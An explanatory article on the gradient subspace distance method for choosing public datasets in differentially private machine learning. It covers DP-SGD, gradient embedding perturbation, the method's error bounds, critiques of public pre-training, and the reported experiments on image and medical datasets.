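# Choosing public datasets for private machine learning: the gradient subspace distance of Gu, Kamath and Wu

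## Private training, public data and Kamath's work on combining them

Gradient subspace distance (GSD) measures how well a public dataset suits a private machine learning task. Xin Gu and Zhiwei Steven Wu of Carnegie Mellon University and Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo proposed it for people who train models on sensitive records, such as medical images, under a formal guarantee called differential privacy. This guarantee reduces accuracy. Public data can recover much of the lost accuracy, but a badly chosen public dataset may not help, or may even make the model worse than using no public data. GSD scores each candidate dataset before private training starts, and the dataset with the lowest score should help most.

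### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Neural networks memorize some of their training data, and attackers have recovered training examples from published models. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, puts a provable limit on such leaks. It is a property of an algorithm rather than of a dataset. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set E of possible outputs,

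Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

When A is a training procedure, its output is the trained model. The inequality means that adding or removing one person's record barely changes which models are likely to come out, so anyone who studies the model can learn little about that record. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger protection. Because the bound grows exponentially with ε, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8, a value many published results use. The δ term is usually tiny and allows for rare outcomes where the probabilities differ by more than this factor.

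The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent takes a batch of examples, works out the gradient (the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest) and moves the parameters the opposite way. A DP-SGD step goes like this:

1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
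2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length c, by multiplying gᵢ by min(1, c/‖gᵢ‖). Long gradients shrink, short ones stay as they are, and no direction changes.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the sum: an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ in each of the p coordinates, one coordinate per model parameter.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters as usual.

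Clipping ensures that one record moves the sum by at most c, so the trainer can set σ in proportion to c. Without this limit, one odd example could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide it. Every step still leaks a little information, so the trainer has to track the total privacy loss. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to bound this total tightly. It reported 97% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

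The noise in step 3 is a problem for large models. It has p independent coordinates, each with variance σ², so its expected squared length is pσ² and its typical length is about σ√p. For a network of 260,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, that is about 510σ. In 16 dimensions it would be 4σ. But a clipped gradient is at most c long, however many parameters the model has. Suppose σ equals c and the batch holds 500 examples. Even if all 500 gradients had length c and pointed in the same direction, the noise in this network would be slightly longer than their sum. In 16 dimensions it would be less than 1% as long. *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance* (Gu, Kamath and Wu, 2023) starts from this difficulty.

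### Two uses for public data

Public data, in this literature, means data that researchers treat as needing no privacy protection, whether or not they are right to.

The simplest way to use public data is pre-training. The trainer first fits the model to public data without noise, then fine-tunes it on the private data with DP-SGD. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) collected the figures for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Private training from scratch had reached 39.39% accuracy at ε = 8, against at least 86.7% for ordinary training. After pre-training on 4 billion Web images, private fine-tuning reached 86.8% at ε = 1, a far stricter privacy setting.

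Pre-training also helps non-private models, but much less. To explain why private training benefits more, Ganesh and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* that training must first find a good region of the loss landscape and then settle to a minimum within it. They suggest that noise does most of its damage during the search for that region, which can be done with public data instead.

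The other use is pre-conditioning, which directly reduces the σ√p noise. During training, gradients tend to stay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters. If the trainer knew that subspace, they could project each private gradient into it and add noise only there. If 16 dimensions were enough, the noise would be 4σ instead of 510σ. Finding the subspace from the private gradients would itself leak information, so the trainer finds it from public gradients and hopes that the two subspaces are close. Gradient embedding perturbation (GEP) is one such method.

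Both uses require the trainer to choose a public dataset. If part of the private collection is already public, that part is the natural choice. Otherwise, trainers had little guidance. Tramèr and colleagues listed the public data that researchers had used for the same private task, CIFAR-10. The list included CIFAR-100 (a sister dataset with 100 classes), ImageNet with labels, ImageNet without labels, 2,000 random ImageNet pictures, and a single 600 × 225 pixel image engineered for the purpose.

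### Kamath's earlier papers on public data

Kamath had already worked on both the practice and the theory of using public data before he took up this question. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Yu, Naik, Kamath and colleagues adapted pre-trained language models to new tasks under differential privacy by training only a small number of parameters. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 at ε = 6.8 on DART, a task of turning structured data into sentences. The models' BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human-written reference sentences, were 38.5, 42.0, 43.1 and 43.8 from smallest to largest. The non-private score was 48.1.

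Bigger models did better, which seems at odds with the σ√p calculation. This is partly because p counts only the parameters being trained. A huge model with most of its weights frozen can have a small p and still keep what it learned from public text. In 2026 the Cheriton School of Computer Science reported, in *Gautam Kamath and colleagues receive runner-up 2026 Caspar Bowden PET Award*, that a private training framework, apparently this one, had led to deployments at Microsoft and other organizations.

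Bie, Kamath and Singhal (2022), in *Private Estimation with Public Data*, studied how a small amount of public data can help with a much simpler problem, estimating a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in d dimensions. A private estimator normally needs some advance idea of where the data lie, because its noise must be scaled to the range the data might cover. The vaguer that idea is, the more private samples it needs. They proved that d + 1 public samples remove the need for these extra private samples, even when the public samples come from a Gaussian that barely overlaps with the private one. Public data can therefore be useful without resembling the private data in every respect, as long as it provides the right information, which here is a rough location and scale.

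### Whether scraped data is public

*Position* is a critique of pre-training on public data and fine-tuning privately, the approach Yu and colleagues had taken a year earlier. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini first posted the paper in December 2022 and published it in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where it won a best paper award.

Their main objection is that the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on customers' chat messages at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹² and advertises the result as private. A user named Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that the number came from the pre-training data, which it never promised to protect. Although the company is invented, GPT-2 can reproduce the phone number of a real Peter W., because the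 number appeared in documents he sent to the government. GPT-2's training data also contained a chat log of several thousand messages on sensitive political topics, whose participants probably didn't know they had been recorded.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm by learning personal information that is already online. They compare it to someone who collects scattered personal details and posts them in one convenient place. They also doubt that a better public explanation of what the guarantee covers would be enough, because people already struggle with differential privacy when there is only one kind of data, and they think splitting it into two tiers makes this worse. They fear that disappointed users would come to distrust differential privacy where it works properly, as in the US census, but have no data showing that this has happened.

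The obvious solution is to make the pre-training private as well. Google did this with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, announced as the most capable model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), cites and repeats Tramèr and colleagues' complaint that private fine-tuning alone can create "a false sense of security". But private pre-training greatly reduced the model's performance. According to *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025), VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019.

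Most users will not accept a six-year setback, so fine-tuning remains the practical option. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes how companies can adapt Google's models privately, with the stated aim of protecting "specific fine-tuning datasets" from extraction. This aim is precise, but it would not help Peter W. because it does not cover pre-training data. Rinberg and Pawelczyk (2024), in *When is Differentially Private Finetuning Actually Private?*, raise the related concern that differential privacy offers no guarantee about what an output reveals to someone with background information, and a pre-trained language model has already learned from a great deal of data before private fine-tuning begins.

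### Whether the benchmarks resemble sensitive tasks

Even if those problems were solved and a strong model were pre-trained on harmless data, Tramèr and colleagues doubt that the published results show it would work on sensitive tasks. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pre-trained on ImageNet has already learned to recognize cats and airplanes before it is trained on any "private" pictures. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, gets 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on it, which is perfect privacy (ε = 0) and leaves almost no room for private learning to improve the result. In another popular set-up, the public data is JFT, a collection of 4 billion images that Google has never released, and the private data is ImageNet, which any researcher can download.

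They describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data represents the sensitive tasks well, and a pre-trained model with a little private fine-tuning is enough. In "Privacyland", public data doesn't represent those tasks well, and pre-training on the Web may help little. Benchmarks made of Web photographs can't be used to determine which world we are in. They cite PatchCamelyon as a hint of Privacyland. Another large image-text model scored 59.6% on this medical dataset without further training, when guessing would give 50%. They advise testing on sensitive data that its owners have released for research, such as medical records and scans, email collections or user reviews.

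The 2024 text of *Position* discusses some researchers who took the advice. Leonard Berrada and colleagues pre-trained on large photograph collections, fine-tuned privately on chest X-rays, and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence for Transfermania, but note that Berrada's team never trained privately from scratch, so nobody knows how much the public data contributed.

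Thaker, Setlur and colleagues (2024), including Wu, the third author of the GSD paper, made that comparison in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*. They chose three tasks on which a CLIP model does badly without training on them: detecting tumors in lymph node tissue (PatchCamelyon, 51.2% accuracy) and classifying two sets of satellite images, one with 62 classes (1.64%) and one with 45 (56.3%). They then compared private training from scratch with private training on top of the model's public features. Using the public features gave better results on all three datasets, by up to 67%. Their theoretical explanation resembles pre-conditioning. If the public and private tasks share a low-dimensional subspace, public data can be used to find it, and private training then only has to learn within it.

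This is good evidence that public data can help with an unfamiliar task, but weaker evidence that it can help with a sensitive one. The large gains came on satellite images, and on the medical task the best method beat training from scratch by no more than 4%. Satellite images were also not entirely new to the model, since about 600,000 of the 2 billion pre-training images (0.03%) were of that kind. Thaker and colleagues found that features from a smaller public collection of 14 million images gave lower accuracy, so the choice of public data still mattered.

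In an August 2024 interview with AIhub, *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining*, Kamath repeated that sensitive data may differ in kind from anything publicly available, and said "it thus remains to be seen" whether models of this sort are useful in real applications.

### What very large models cost in privacy

Public pre-training works best with very large models, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that people cannot run those on their own devices. When they wrote, the best private ImageNet models had over 250 million parameters, and the language models in recent private fine-tuning papers were 100 to 10,000 times the size of MobileBERT, a language model small enough for a phone. So users have to send their data to a cloud service. A company that needs a certain accuracy might have to choose between a large model with private fine-tuning,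 which protects the people in the training data but exposes users' data, and a small model without private fine-tuning, which protects users' data but not the people in the training data. Encryption could in principle protect the uploaded data, but it was several orders of magnitude too slow.

Thaker and colleagues partly answer this objection. In their experiments, the most accurate private method was usually the one that needed the least computation, linear probing, which freezes the whole network and trains only a final layer on its outputs. For PatchCamelyon, that layer has roughly 1,000 parameters (two classes times 512 features), and the noise is about 32σ. Training becomes much lighter, but using the finished model still requires running the full network, so linear probing does little for a user whose phone cannot hold it. The improvement in small models since 2022, which a footnote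 in *Position* acknowledges, probably does more to weaken the objection.

### Where the GSD paper fits

GSD is relevant to the argument about benchmarks because whether a task lies in Transfermania or Privacyland depends on the available public data, and GSD attempts to measure this for one pair of datasets at a time. Gu and colleagues cite the recommendations in *Position* as their reason for adding two medical image collections, one of chest X-rays and one of skin lesions, to the usual benchmarks. They do not address the other two objections. They treat public data as data "not subject to any privacy constraint", and a scraped dataset full of phone numbers could get an excellent score.

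Gu and colleagues first presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop on distribution shifts in 2022, at about the time *Position* came out. They posted a full version in March 2023. A month later *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a survey of the field with Kamath among its many authors, listed the method as a way to predict how useful a public dataset will be. Gu and colleagues published the paper in April 2025 at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, and revised the online version that July.

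In the workshop version's abstract, Gu and colleagues wrote that experiments suggest a model's accuracy rises steadily as the distance falls, and that the method causes only a minimal additional loss of privacy. By March 2023 they had added a theoretical analysis, changed "suggests" to "shows", and removed the sentence about privacy loss from the abstract, though they still defend the point in the body of the paper.

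## How the distance is computed and what its error bound shows

By March 2023, Gu and colleagues had added theory covering only one private training method, GEP. GSD is easiest to understand as a prediction of how well GEP will work with a given public dataset.

### How GEP uses public gradients

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Let Privacy Overbill Utility*, designed GEP to reduce the noise in DP-SGD. (Da Yu also led the language-model study with Kamath.) The most basic form of pre-conditioning throws away whatever part of a private gradient lies outside the public subspace, but GEP keeps it. One training step goes like this:

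1. Compute the gradients of some public examples on the current model, and find k perpendicular directions that capture most of their variation. These directions, each of length 1, are the rows of a k × p matrix B.
2. Project the private gradients into this subspace. If the rows of G are the n private gradients, then W = GBᵀ holds k coordinates for each of them, called its embedding.
3. Compute what the projection missed, R = G − WB. Each row of R is one example's residual.
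4. Clip every embedding to a maximum length S₁ and every residual to a maximum length S₂.
5. Add up the embeddings and the residuals separately, and add Gaussian noise to each sum in proportion to its own threshold.
6. Turn the noisy embedding back into a p-dimensional vector, add the noisy residual, divide by n and update the model.

The residual still has p coordinates, so GEP does not remove the σ√p problem. But a trainer who expects short residuals can set S₂ low, which reduces the noise. Yu and colleagues used clipping thresholds of 10 for ordinary gradients and 2 for residuals. Suppose a network has 260,000 parameters, k = 1,000, and σ now stands for the noise per unit of clipping length. The noise would then be about 5,100σ long in DP-SGD and about 1,500σ long in GEP, where most of it comes from the residual. If the public dataset is badly chosen, its directions miss much of the private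 gradients and the residuals get longer. The trainer must then either raise S₂ and add more noise, or keep it low and clip away real signal.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, Yu and colleagues reached 74.9% accuracy with GEP and 56.4% with DP-SGD. Abadi and colleagues had reported 73% at the same ε, but their model was first trained on CIFAR-100. When Yu and colleagues discarded the residual, GEP's accuracy fell to 63.0%. On MNIST, GEP without the residual reached 95.9%, below DP-SGD's 97.2%. Without the residual, every update lacks whatever the projection missed, and neither more private data nor weaker privacy corrects that error.

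The public data in these experiments was 2,000 ImageNet pictures with random labels. Random labels can work because the method uses only the directions of the public gradients. In least-squares regression, each example's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by the prediction error. A wrong label changes only the error, so the gradient stays on the same line. This is only a rough guide for deep networks, so Yu and colleagues tested random labels on CIFAR-10. Residuals were about as small with the randomly labeled ImageNet pictures as with 2,000 correctly labeled pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set.

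That result came from an easy test, since ImageNet contains every CIFAR-10 class, so it is weak evidence that the choice of public data hardly matters. The GEP paper's analysis of the residual also covers only public and private gradients that come from the same distribution, so it doesn't help a trainer choose between several public datasets when none of them matches the private one.

### Computing GSD

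Gu and colleagues compare the subspace that GEP would get from the public data with the one it would ideally have, the top-k gradient subspace of the private data. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take a batch of m private examples and a batch of m public ones, and label both at random.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, on the same network with the same initial weights. This gives two m × p matrices, G_priv and G_pub.
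3. Apply a singular value decomposition to each matrix. It finds the direction v₁ along which the batch's gradients are longest overall, then the best direction v₂ perpendicular to v₁, and so on. Each vᵢ has a singular value sᵢ, and sᵢ² is the sum of the squared components of all m gradients along vᵢ.
4. Keep the first k directions from each matrix.
5. Compute the distance between the two k-dimensional subspaces.

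In the experiments, k was 16. For the chest X-rays, m was 2,000 and the network had about 28,000 trainable parameters, so each matrix had about 56 million entries. Processing matrices of this size takes little computation compared with training a model.

The distance in the last step depends on the principal angles between the subspaces. The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to θₖ. Gu and colleagues combine the angles with a formula called the projection metric:

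d = √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ) = √(k − (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ))

The distance is 0 when the subspaces coincide and √k when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Computing it does not require finding each angle, because the sum of the squared cosines equals the sum of the squares of all k² dot products between private and public directions.

Suppose k = 2 and the private subspace contains the directions e₁ and e₂, where e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ are perpendicular and have length 1. Public dataset A has the directions e₁ and cos 30°·e₂ + sin 30°·e₃. Its first direction matches e₁ exactly and its second is 30° from e₂, so d = √(2 − 1 − 0.75) = 0.5. Public dataset B has the directions cos 60°·e₁ + sin 60°·e₃ and e₄. Its angles to the private subspace are 60° and 90°, so d = √(2 − 0.25 − 0) ≈ 1.32. The trainer picks A because its distance is smaller.

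Gradients depend on the network as well as the data, so the distance does too. Two distances are comparable only if they were computed with the same network, weights and k.

### Lemma 1: from distance to residual

Lemma 1 in the paper by Gu and colleagues connects GSD to the size of GEP's residual, which they call the reconstruction error. They measure it by the spectral norm ‖R‖₂, the largest singular value of the residual matrix. Write Π_priv and Π_pub for the projections onto the private and public top-k subspaces. The residual is R = G − GΠ_pub, and adding and subtracting GΠ_priv splits it in two:

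R = G(I − Π_priv) + G(Π_priv − Π_pub)

The first part is what the private gradients lose even when projected into their own best subspace. Its norm is s₍k+1₎, the first singular value left out. The norm of the second part is at most s₁ times the norm of Π_priv − Π_pub. The spectral norm of a matrix is never larger than its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and for Π_priv − Π_pub the Frobenius norm is exactly √2·GSD. Together this gives

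‖R‖₂ ≤ √2 · s₁ · GSD + s₍k+1₎

So a small distance guarantees a small residual, as long as s₍k+1₎ is also small.

Projecting a matrix can never increase its spectral norm, so ‖R‖₂ is at most s₁ whatever public data the trainer uses, even random noise. The lemma therefore adds information only if its right-hand side is below s₁, which requires GSD to be below 1/√2, or about 0.71. The √2 in the lemma is unnecessary, because the spectral norm of Π_priv − Π_pub equals the sine of the largest principal angle, which is never more than GSD. Removing it would raise the limit on GSD to 1.

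A larger problem is that upper bounds do not prove a ranking, since the dataset with the smaller bound can have the larger actual residual. This can easily happen with GSD because the formula weights all k directions equally, while the private gradients may be far longer in some directions than in others. Suppose that in the example above the singular values are s₁ = 10 along e₁, s₂ = 1 along e₂ and 0 elsewhere, and add two more public datasets, C and D.

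| Public dataset | Directions | GSD | Bound from Lemma 1 | Actual ‖R‖₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | e₁; e₂ tilted by 30° | 0.50 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| B | e₁ tilted by 60°; e₄ | 1.32 | 18.7 | 8.7 |
| C | e₁ tilted by 30°; e₂ | 0.50 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| D | e₁; e₃ | 1.00 | 14.1 | 1.0 |

A and C have the same distance, but C's residual is ten times as large because C misses the most important direction. D's distance is twice C's, but its residual is a fifth as large, so a trainer who relied on GSD would wrongly choose C over D. The singular values in this example are invented, but steep drops like this are normal. Gu and colleagues plotted the top 500 singular values during training and found that a small fraction were extremely large and the rest were close to zero.

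### Theorem 1: from residual to excess risk

Theorem 1 extends the lemma to the finished model. Its subject is the excess risk, the expected gap between the loss of the privately trained model and the lowest loss possible:

E[L(w̄)] − L(w*) ≤ O( √(k log(1/δ)) / (nε) ) + O( d̄ · √(p log(1/δ)) / (nε) )

Here w̄ is the average of the weights over all training steps, w* is the best possible set of weights, and n is the number of private examples. d̄ is the average over all steps of dₜ², where dₜ is the right-hand side of Lemma 1 at step t. The first term comes from the noise on the embedding and the second from the noise on the residual. If d̄ were 0, the bound would not depend on the number of parameters p. The bound follows from one of the same form that Yu and colleagues had already proved, with the size of the residual in place of dₜ, because Lemma 1 shows that dₜ is at least as large.

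The theorem requires a convex loss, meaning one whose surface has no separate valleys. The loss of a deep network is not convex, but one of the GEP experiments does meet the requirement. For the chest X-rays, Gu and colleagues trained only the final classification layer of a ready-made network, which is a convex problem with the usual loss functions. They describe the excess risk as "measured by the error on the test set", although L in the theorem is the average loss on the training examples.

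The bound is very loose even where the assumptions hold. Yu and colleagues measured the residual at each step by the length of its longest row, which corresponds to the worst single example. Gu and colleagues restate the result with the spectral norm of the whole matrix. This is valid because no row is longer than the spectral norm, but the spectral norm grows with the number of examples. Suppose 50,000 private gradients of length 1 (the longest the theorem allows) have a tenth of their total squared length along the top direction. Then s₁ is about 71, and dₜ is at least 100 times GSD. Private gradient descent without public data has a bound of √(p log(1/δ))/(nε), which corresponds to d̄ = 1, so GSD would typically have to be below 0.01 to improve on it. Neither paper makes this calculation, but Yu and colleagues concede that even their tighter version "does not explicitly improve over previous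 result".

Theorem 1 therefore gives a reason to expect that distance affects GEP's accuracy through the residual. It doesn't show how much a given distance will reduce accuracy, or guarantee that the nearest dataset is the best one.

### A possible missing factor in the reported distances

With k = 16, the formula for GSD can give values up to √16 = 4, but the distances Gu and colleagues report in the March 2023 text all lie between 0.15 and 0.98. The largest is between chest X-rays and the everyday photographs of CIFAR-100. Taken literally, 0.98 means that the squared cosines add up to 15.04 out of a possible 16, so the two datasets would have almost the same top gradient directions, which is hard to believe of the worst match in the paper.

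The published values make more sense if the code divided each distance by √k, which would make the maximum 1 and that pair nearly perpendicular. This is an inference, because neither the definition nor the pseudocode in that text includes the division. It would not affect any ranking, because it would divide every distance by 4.

The division would, however, lower the limit in Lemma 1 from 0.71 to about 0.18 on the reported scale. Only one reported value is below that, the 0.15 for chest X-rays when the public data comes from the same collection. Dropping the unnecessary √2 would raise the limit to 0.25, and two more values, both for CIFAR-10, would fall below it. For all the other pairs, the lemma would allow a residual as large as the gradients. If there was no division, every pair in the GEP experiments is below the 0.71 limit, since the largest distance there is 0.55.

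The lemma requires the same k in GSD and in GEP, but Gu and colleagues measured the distance with 16 directions and ran GEP with 100 on the chest X-rays. For the other datasets they followed the settings of Yu and colleagues, who used between 500 and 2,000 directions on CIFAR-10. The measured distance is therefore not quite the one in the lemma, and it could be small for two datasets that agree well on the first 16 directions but badly on the next thousand.

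### Whether gradients really lie in few dimensions

GEP and GSD both assume that a few directions contain most of what matters in the gradients. There is good evidence that these directions contain most of the gradients' length. Some of it comes from the singular values that Gu and colleagues plotted. Yu and colleagues also measured the stable rank of the gradients in a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. The stable rank is the sum of all squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and it is roughly the number of directions that matter. It stayed small throughout training, even for a group of 13,824 parameters. The stable rank of the residuals was about ten times higher, so what the projection leaves out is spread over more directions and is hard to compress further.

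But a model may learn in directions other than those where its gradients are largest. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) projected each training update onto a small subspace with which the gradient approximately aligns, and the training loss stopped falling. The part of the update that the projection removed had looked negligible, but it was evidently what reduced the loss.

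This finding does not refute GEP. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* takes its subspace from the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss surface curves, rather than from the gradients of individual examples. GEP also keeps the residual, so it never confines training to the subspace. The finding is a bigger problem for GSD as a general measure of a dataset's usefulness, because GSD ignores everything outside the top k directions.

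A trainer could also choose the subspace at random, without public data. Yu and colleagues considered this and found that it reconstructs gradients poorly. This is expected, because a random 1,000-dimensional subspace of a 260,000-dimensional space retains on average only 0.4% of a gradient's squared length. *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (2025) uses random projections for private training, but to save memory. Its method shows that a trainer can get a smaller space to work in without public data. It is weak evidence either way about whether gradients lie in few dimensions, because a random subspace is chosen without regard to where they lie.

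### Measuring once, at the start

Theorem 1 depends on the distance at every training step. Measuring it that often would require fresh private examples each time, which would leak information and slow training, so Gu and colleagues measure it once, on the initial weights.

Gu, Kamath and Wu support using one early measurement with a single figure. They trained ResNet20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and recomputed the distance to each public dataset at every iteration. The distances changed, but their order was "preserved at almost all times". If the order is the same at every step, it is also the same for the average, so one early measurement can rank the datasets even though it gives the wrong distances for later steps.

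This is weak evidence for a general rule because it covers only one network and one private dataset, and the training used ordinary gradient descent without privacy noise. The noise would have changed the path the weights took. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PE-SGD*, criticize earlier private training methods for keeping one projection subspace throughout training. GEP avoids that criticism because it finds a new subspace at every step, but a trainer who chooses the public data from a single early measurement still assumes that the first gradients are representative of later ones.

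This assumption is safer when most of the network is frozen. If only the final layer is trained, as in the chest X-ray experiment with GEP, each gradient is a product of the example's features and its prediction errors. The features stay fixed during training, so the gradient subspaces can change less. A network trained from random weights lacks this constraint because its features change as it learns.

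## How well the distance predicted results

Theorem 1 does not cover deep networks when the distance is measured only once, early on, so the practical case for GSD depends on experiments. Gu and colleagues measured the distance from each of five private datasets to several public ones. They then trained a model privately with each public dataset and checked whether smaller distances corresponded to better models.

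### The set-up

All the private training used ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Three of the private datasets are standard benchmarks: CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits cropped from photographs of house numbers) and Fashion MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothes). The other two are medical. ChestX-ray14 has about 100,000 chest X-rays labeled with 14 lung diseases, and HAM10000 has 10,000 pictures of skin lesions. Some diagnoses in the medical data are much more common than others, so a model could get high accuracy by always giving the most common answer. Gu and colleagues therefore measured performance on these two datasets with AUC, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking.

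The public candidates for each task usually included some images from the same source as the private dataset, plus others that were more or less closely related to it. The candidates for the medical tasks included two collections from the data-sharing site Kaggle. KagChest has X-rays of children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou, and KagSkin has pictures of benign and malignant moles.

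The same-source images came from the test sets. Gu and colleagues treated the first 300 test images as public and used the next 300 as the private batch for measuring distance. For ChestX-ray14, they used 2,000 images in each group. They computed every distance without privacy protection, so the privacy guarantee of ε = 2 covers only the training.

The March 2023 version of the paper does not say whether Gu, Kamath and Wu removed the public images from the test set before scoring the models. If they didn't, they tested the models partly on images already used in training. That would exaggerate the benefit of same-source data, particularly in the experiments that trained on those images with their correct labels.

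### Results with GEP

The first experiments used GEP. For ChestX-ray14, Gu and colleagues trained the final layer of ResNet152, a large image network pre-trained on ImageNet. They ran this experiment three times for the 2025 revision, with these results:

| Public dataset | Distance | AUC (2025 revision) |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.15 | 68.93% |
| CheXpert | 0.32 | 67.20% |
| None (DP-SGD) | – | 64.76% |
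| CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 48.60% |

CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, raised the AUC by 2.4 points, while CIFAR-100's everyday photographs lowered it by 16 points and left the model no better than chance. GSD ranked the three public datasets correctly. The 2023 version of the paper used KagChest instead of CheXpert. KagChest had a slightly larger distance (0.36) and a slightly lower AUC (66.62%), which is also consistent with a larger distance predicting a worse result.

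The size of the drop with CIFAR-100 is hard to explain by distance alone. GEP keeps the residual, so with a useless public subspace it should behave roughly like DP-SGD with somewhat more noise. Tuning may be part of the reason. Gu and colleagues give only one set of hyperparameters for this task, with a clipping threshold of 3 for the original gradients and 1 for the residuals. If nearly all of a gradient is in the residual, the lower threshold shortens the training steps, and the model may hardly move from its random starting point. Hyperparameters chosen for CIFAR-100 might have avoided much of the drop.

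On the three standard benchmarks, a poor choice did no such damage. These are the accuracies from the 2023 version, with distances in parentheses:

| Private dataset | Nearest public dataset | Second | Third | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100: 58.63% (0.20) | CIFAR-10: 57.64% (0.24) | SVHN: 56.75% (0.28) | 52.16% |
| SVHN | SVHN: 91.32% (0.25) | CIFAR-100: 89.29% (0.31) | MNIST-M: 89.08% (0.39) | 83.21% |
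| Fashion MNIST | Fashion MNIST: 85.25% (0.34) | FLOWER: 84.54% (0.43) | MNIST: 83.91% (0.50) | 79.77% |

MNIST-M has handwritten digits over color photographs, and FLOWER has pictures of 102 kinds of flower. The distance ranked the datasets correctly in every row, but the choice of dataset mattered less than having any public data at all. Using pictures of house numbers as the public data raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.6 points, and switching to the best public dataset added only another 1.9.

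In the CIFAR-10 row, using CIFAR-100 as public data gave a point more accuracy than using CIFAR-10's own images, and CIFAR-100 also had the smaller distance. Gu and colleagues did not expect this, and common sense would have favored the CIFAR-10 images.

The smaller distance may not reflect a real difference. The two CIFAR-10 batches came from the same test set, so the distance of 0.24 between them is mostly an effect of sampling. CIFAR-100 was closer by only 0.04, and a different batch of 300 images might have changed the order. But the order almost never changed during training, when Gu and colleagues used the current private batch at each step. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in selecting one private batch, though it could still be due to chance in selecting the public images.

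### Second-phase pre-training

GSD would be much more useful if it also worked for pre-training, which is the more common way to use public data. Few trainers can afford to pre-train a large network on data of their choice, so most download weights that someone else has trained. Those weights may suit medical images badly, and the noise in DP-SGD makes it harder for the model to adapt. Gu and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch with second-phase pre-training:

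1. Download a pre-trained network and select a small set of parameters to train, either existing layers or new ones. Freeze the rest.
2. Train these parameters on a chosen public dataset, without noise.
3. Starting from the values this produces, train the same parameters on the private data with DP-SGD.

Other researchers had already done this for language models without privacy, but Gu and colleagues believed they were the first to try it with differential privacy.

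They used three networks. In DenseNet121 they trained the final layer and two convolutional layers, and in ResNet152 the final layer and one convolutional layer. For ViT, a vision transformer, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These are the AUCs from the 2023 version, again with distances in parentheses:

| Private dataset | Public dataset | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | ViT |
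|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | HAM10000 | 87.06% (0.50) | 86.83% (0.48) | 84.94% (0.50) |
| HAM10000 | KagSkin | 85.53% (0.68) | 85.95% (0.65) | 81.23% (0.76) |
| HAM10000 | KagChest | 84.88% (0.73) | 85.41% (0.70) | 78.65% (0.93) |
| HAM10000 | CIFAR-100 | 84.92% (0.73) | 85.49% (0.70) | 77.07% (0.97) |
| HAM10000 | None | 85.40% | 85.55% | 73.67% |
| ChestX-ray14 | ChestX-ray14 | 67.53% (0.33) | 67.48% (0.31) | 72.99% (0.44) |
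| ChestX-ray14 | KagChest | 67.40% (0.37) | 67.27% (0.34) | 71.86% (0.59) |
| ChestX-ray14 | CIFAR-100 | 67.28% (0.40) | 66.57% (0.39) | 70.84% (0.98) |
| ChestX-ray14 | None | 67.47% | 66.82% | 70.93% |

For each network, no public dataset gave better results than one with a smaller distance. This is more surprising than the GEP results, because second-phase pre-training doesn't project gradients into a public subspace and Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. GSD seems to measure a more general kind of similarity between datasets.

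GSD cannot measure the quality of the public labels, because it replaces all labels with random ones. The second step learns from the public labels, so a carelessly labeled copy of a good dataset would probably be worse to train on than the original, even though its distance would be about the same.

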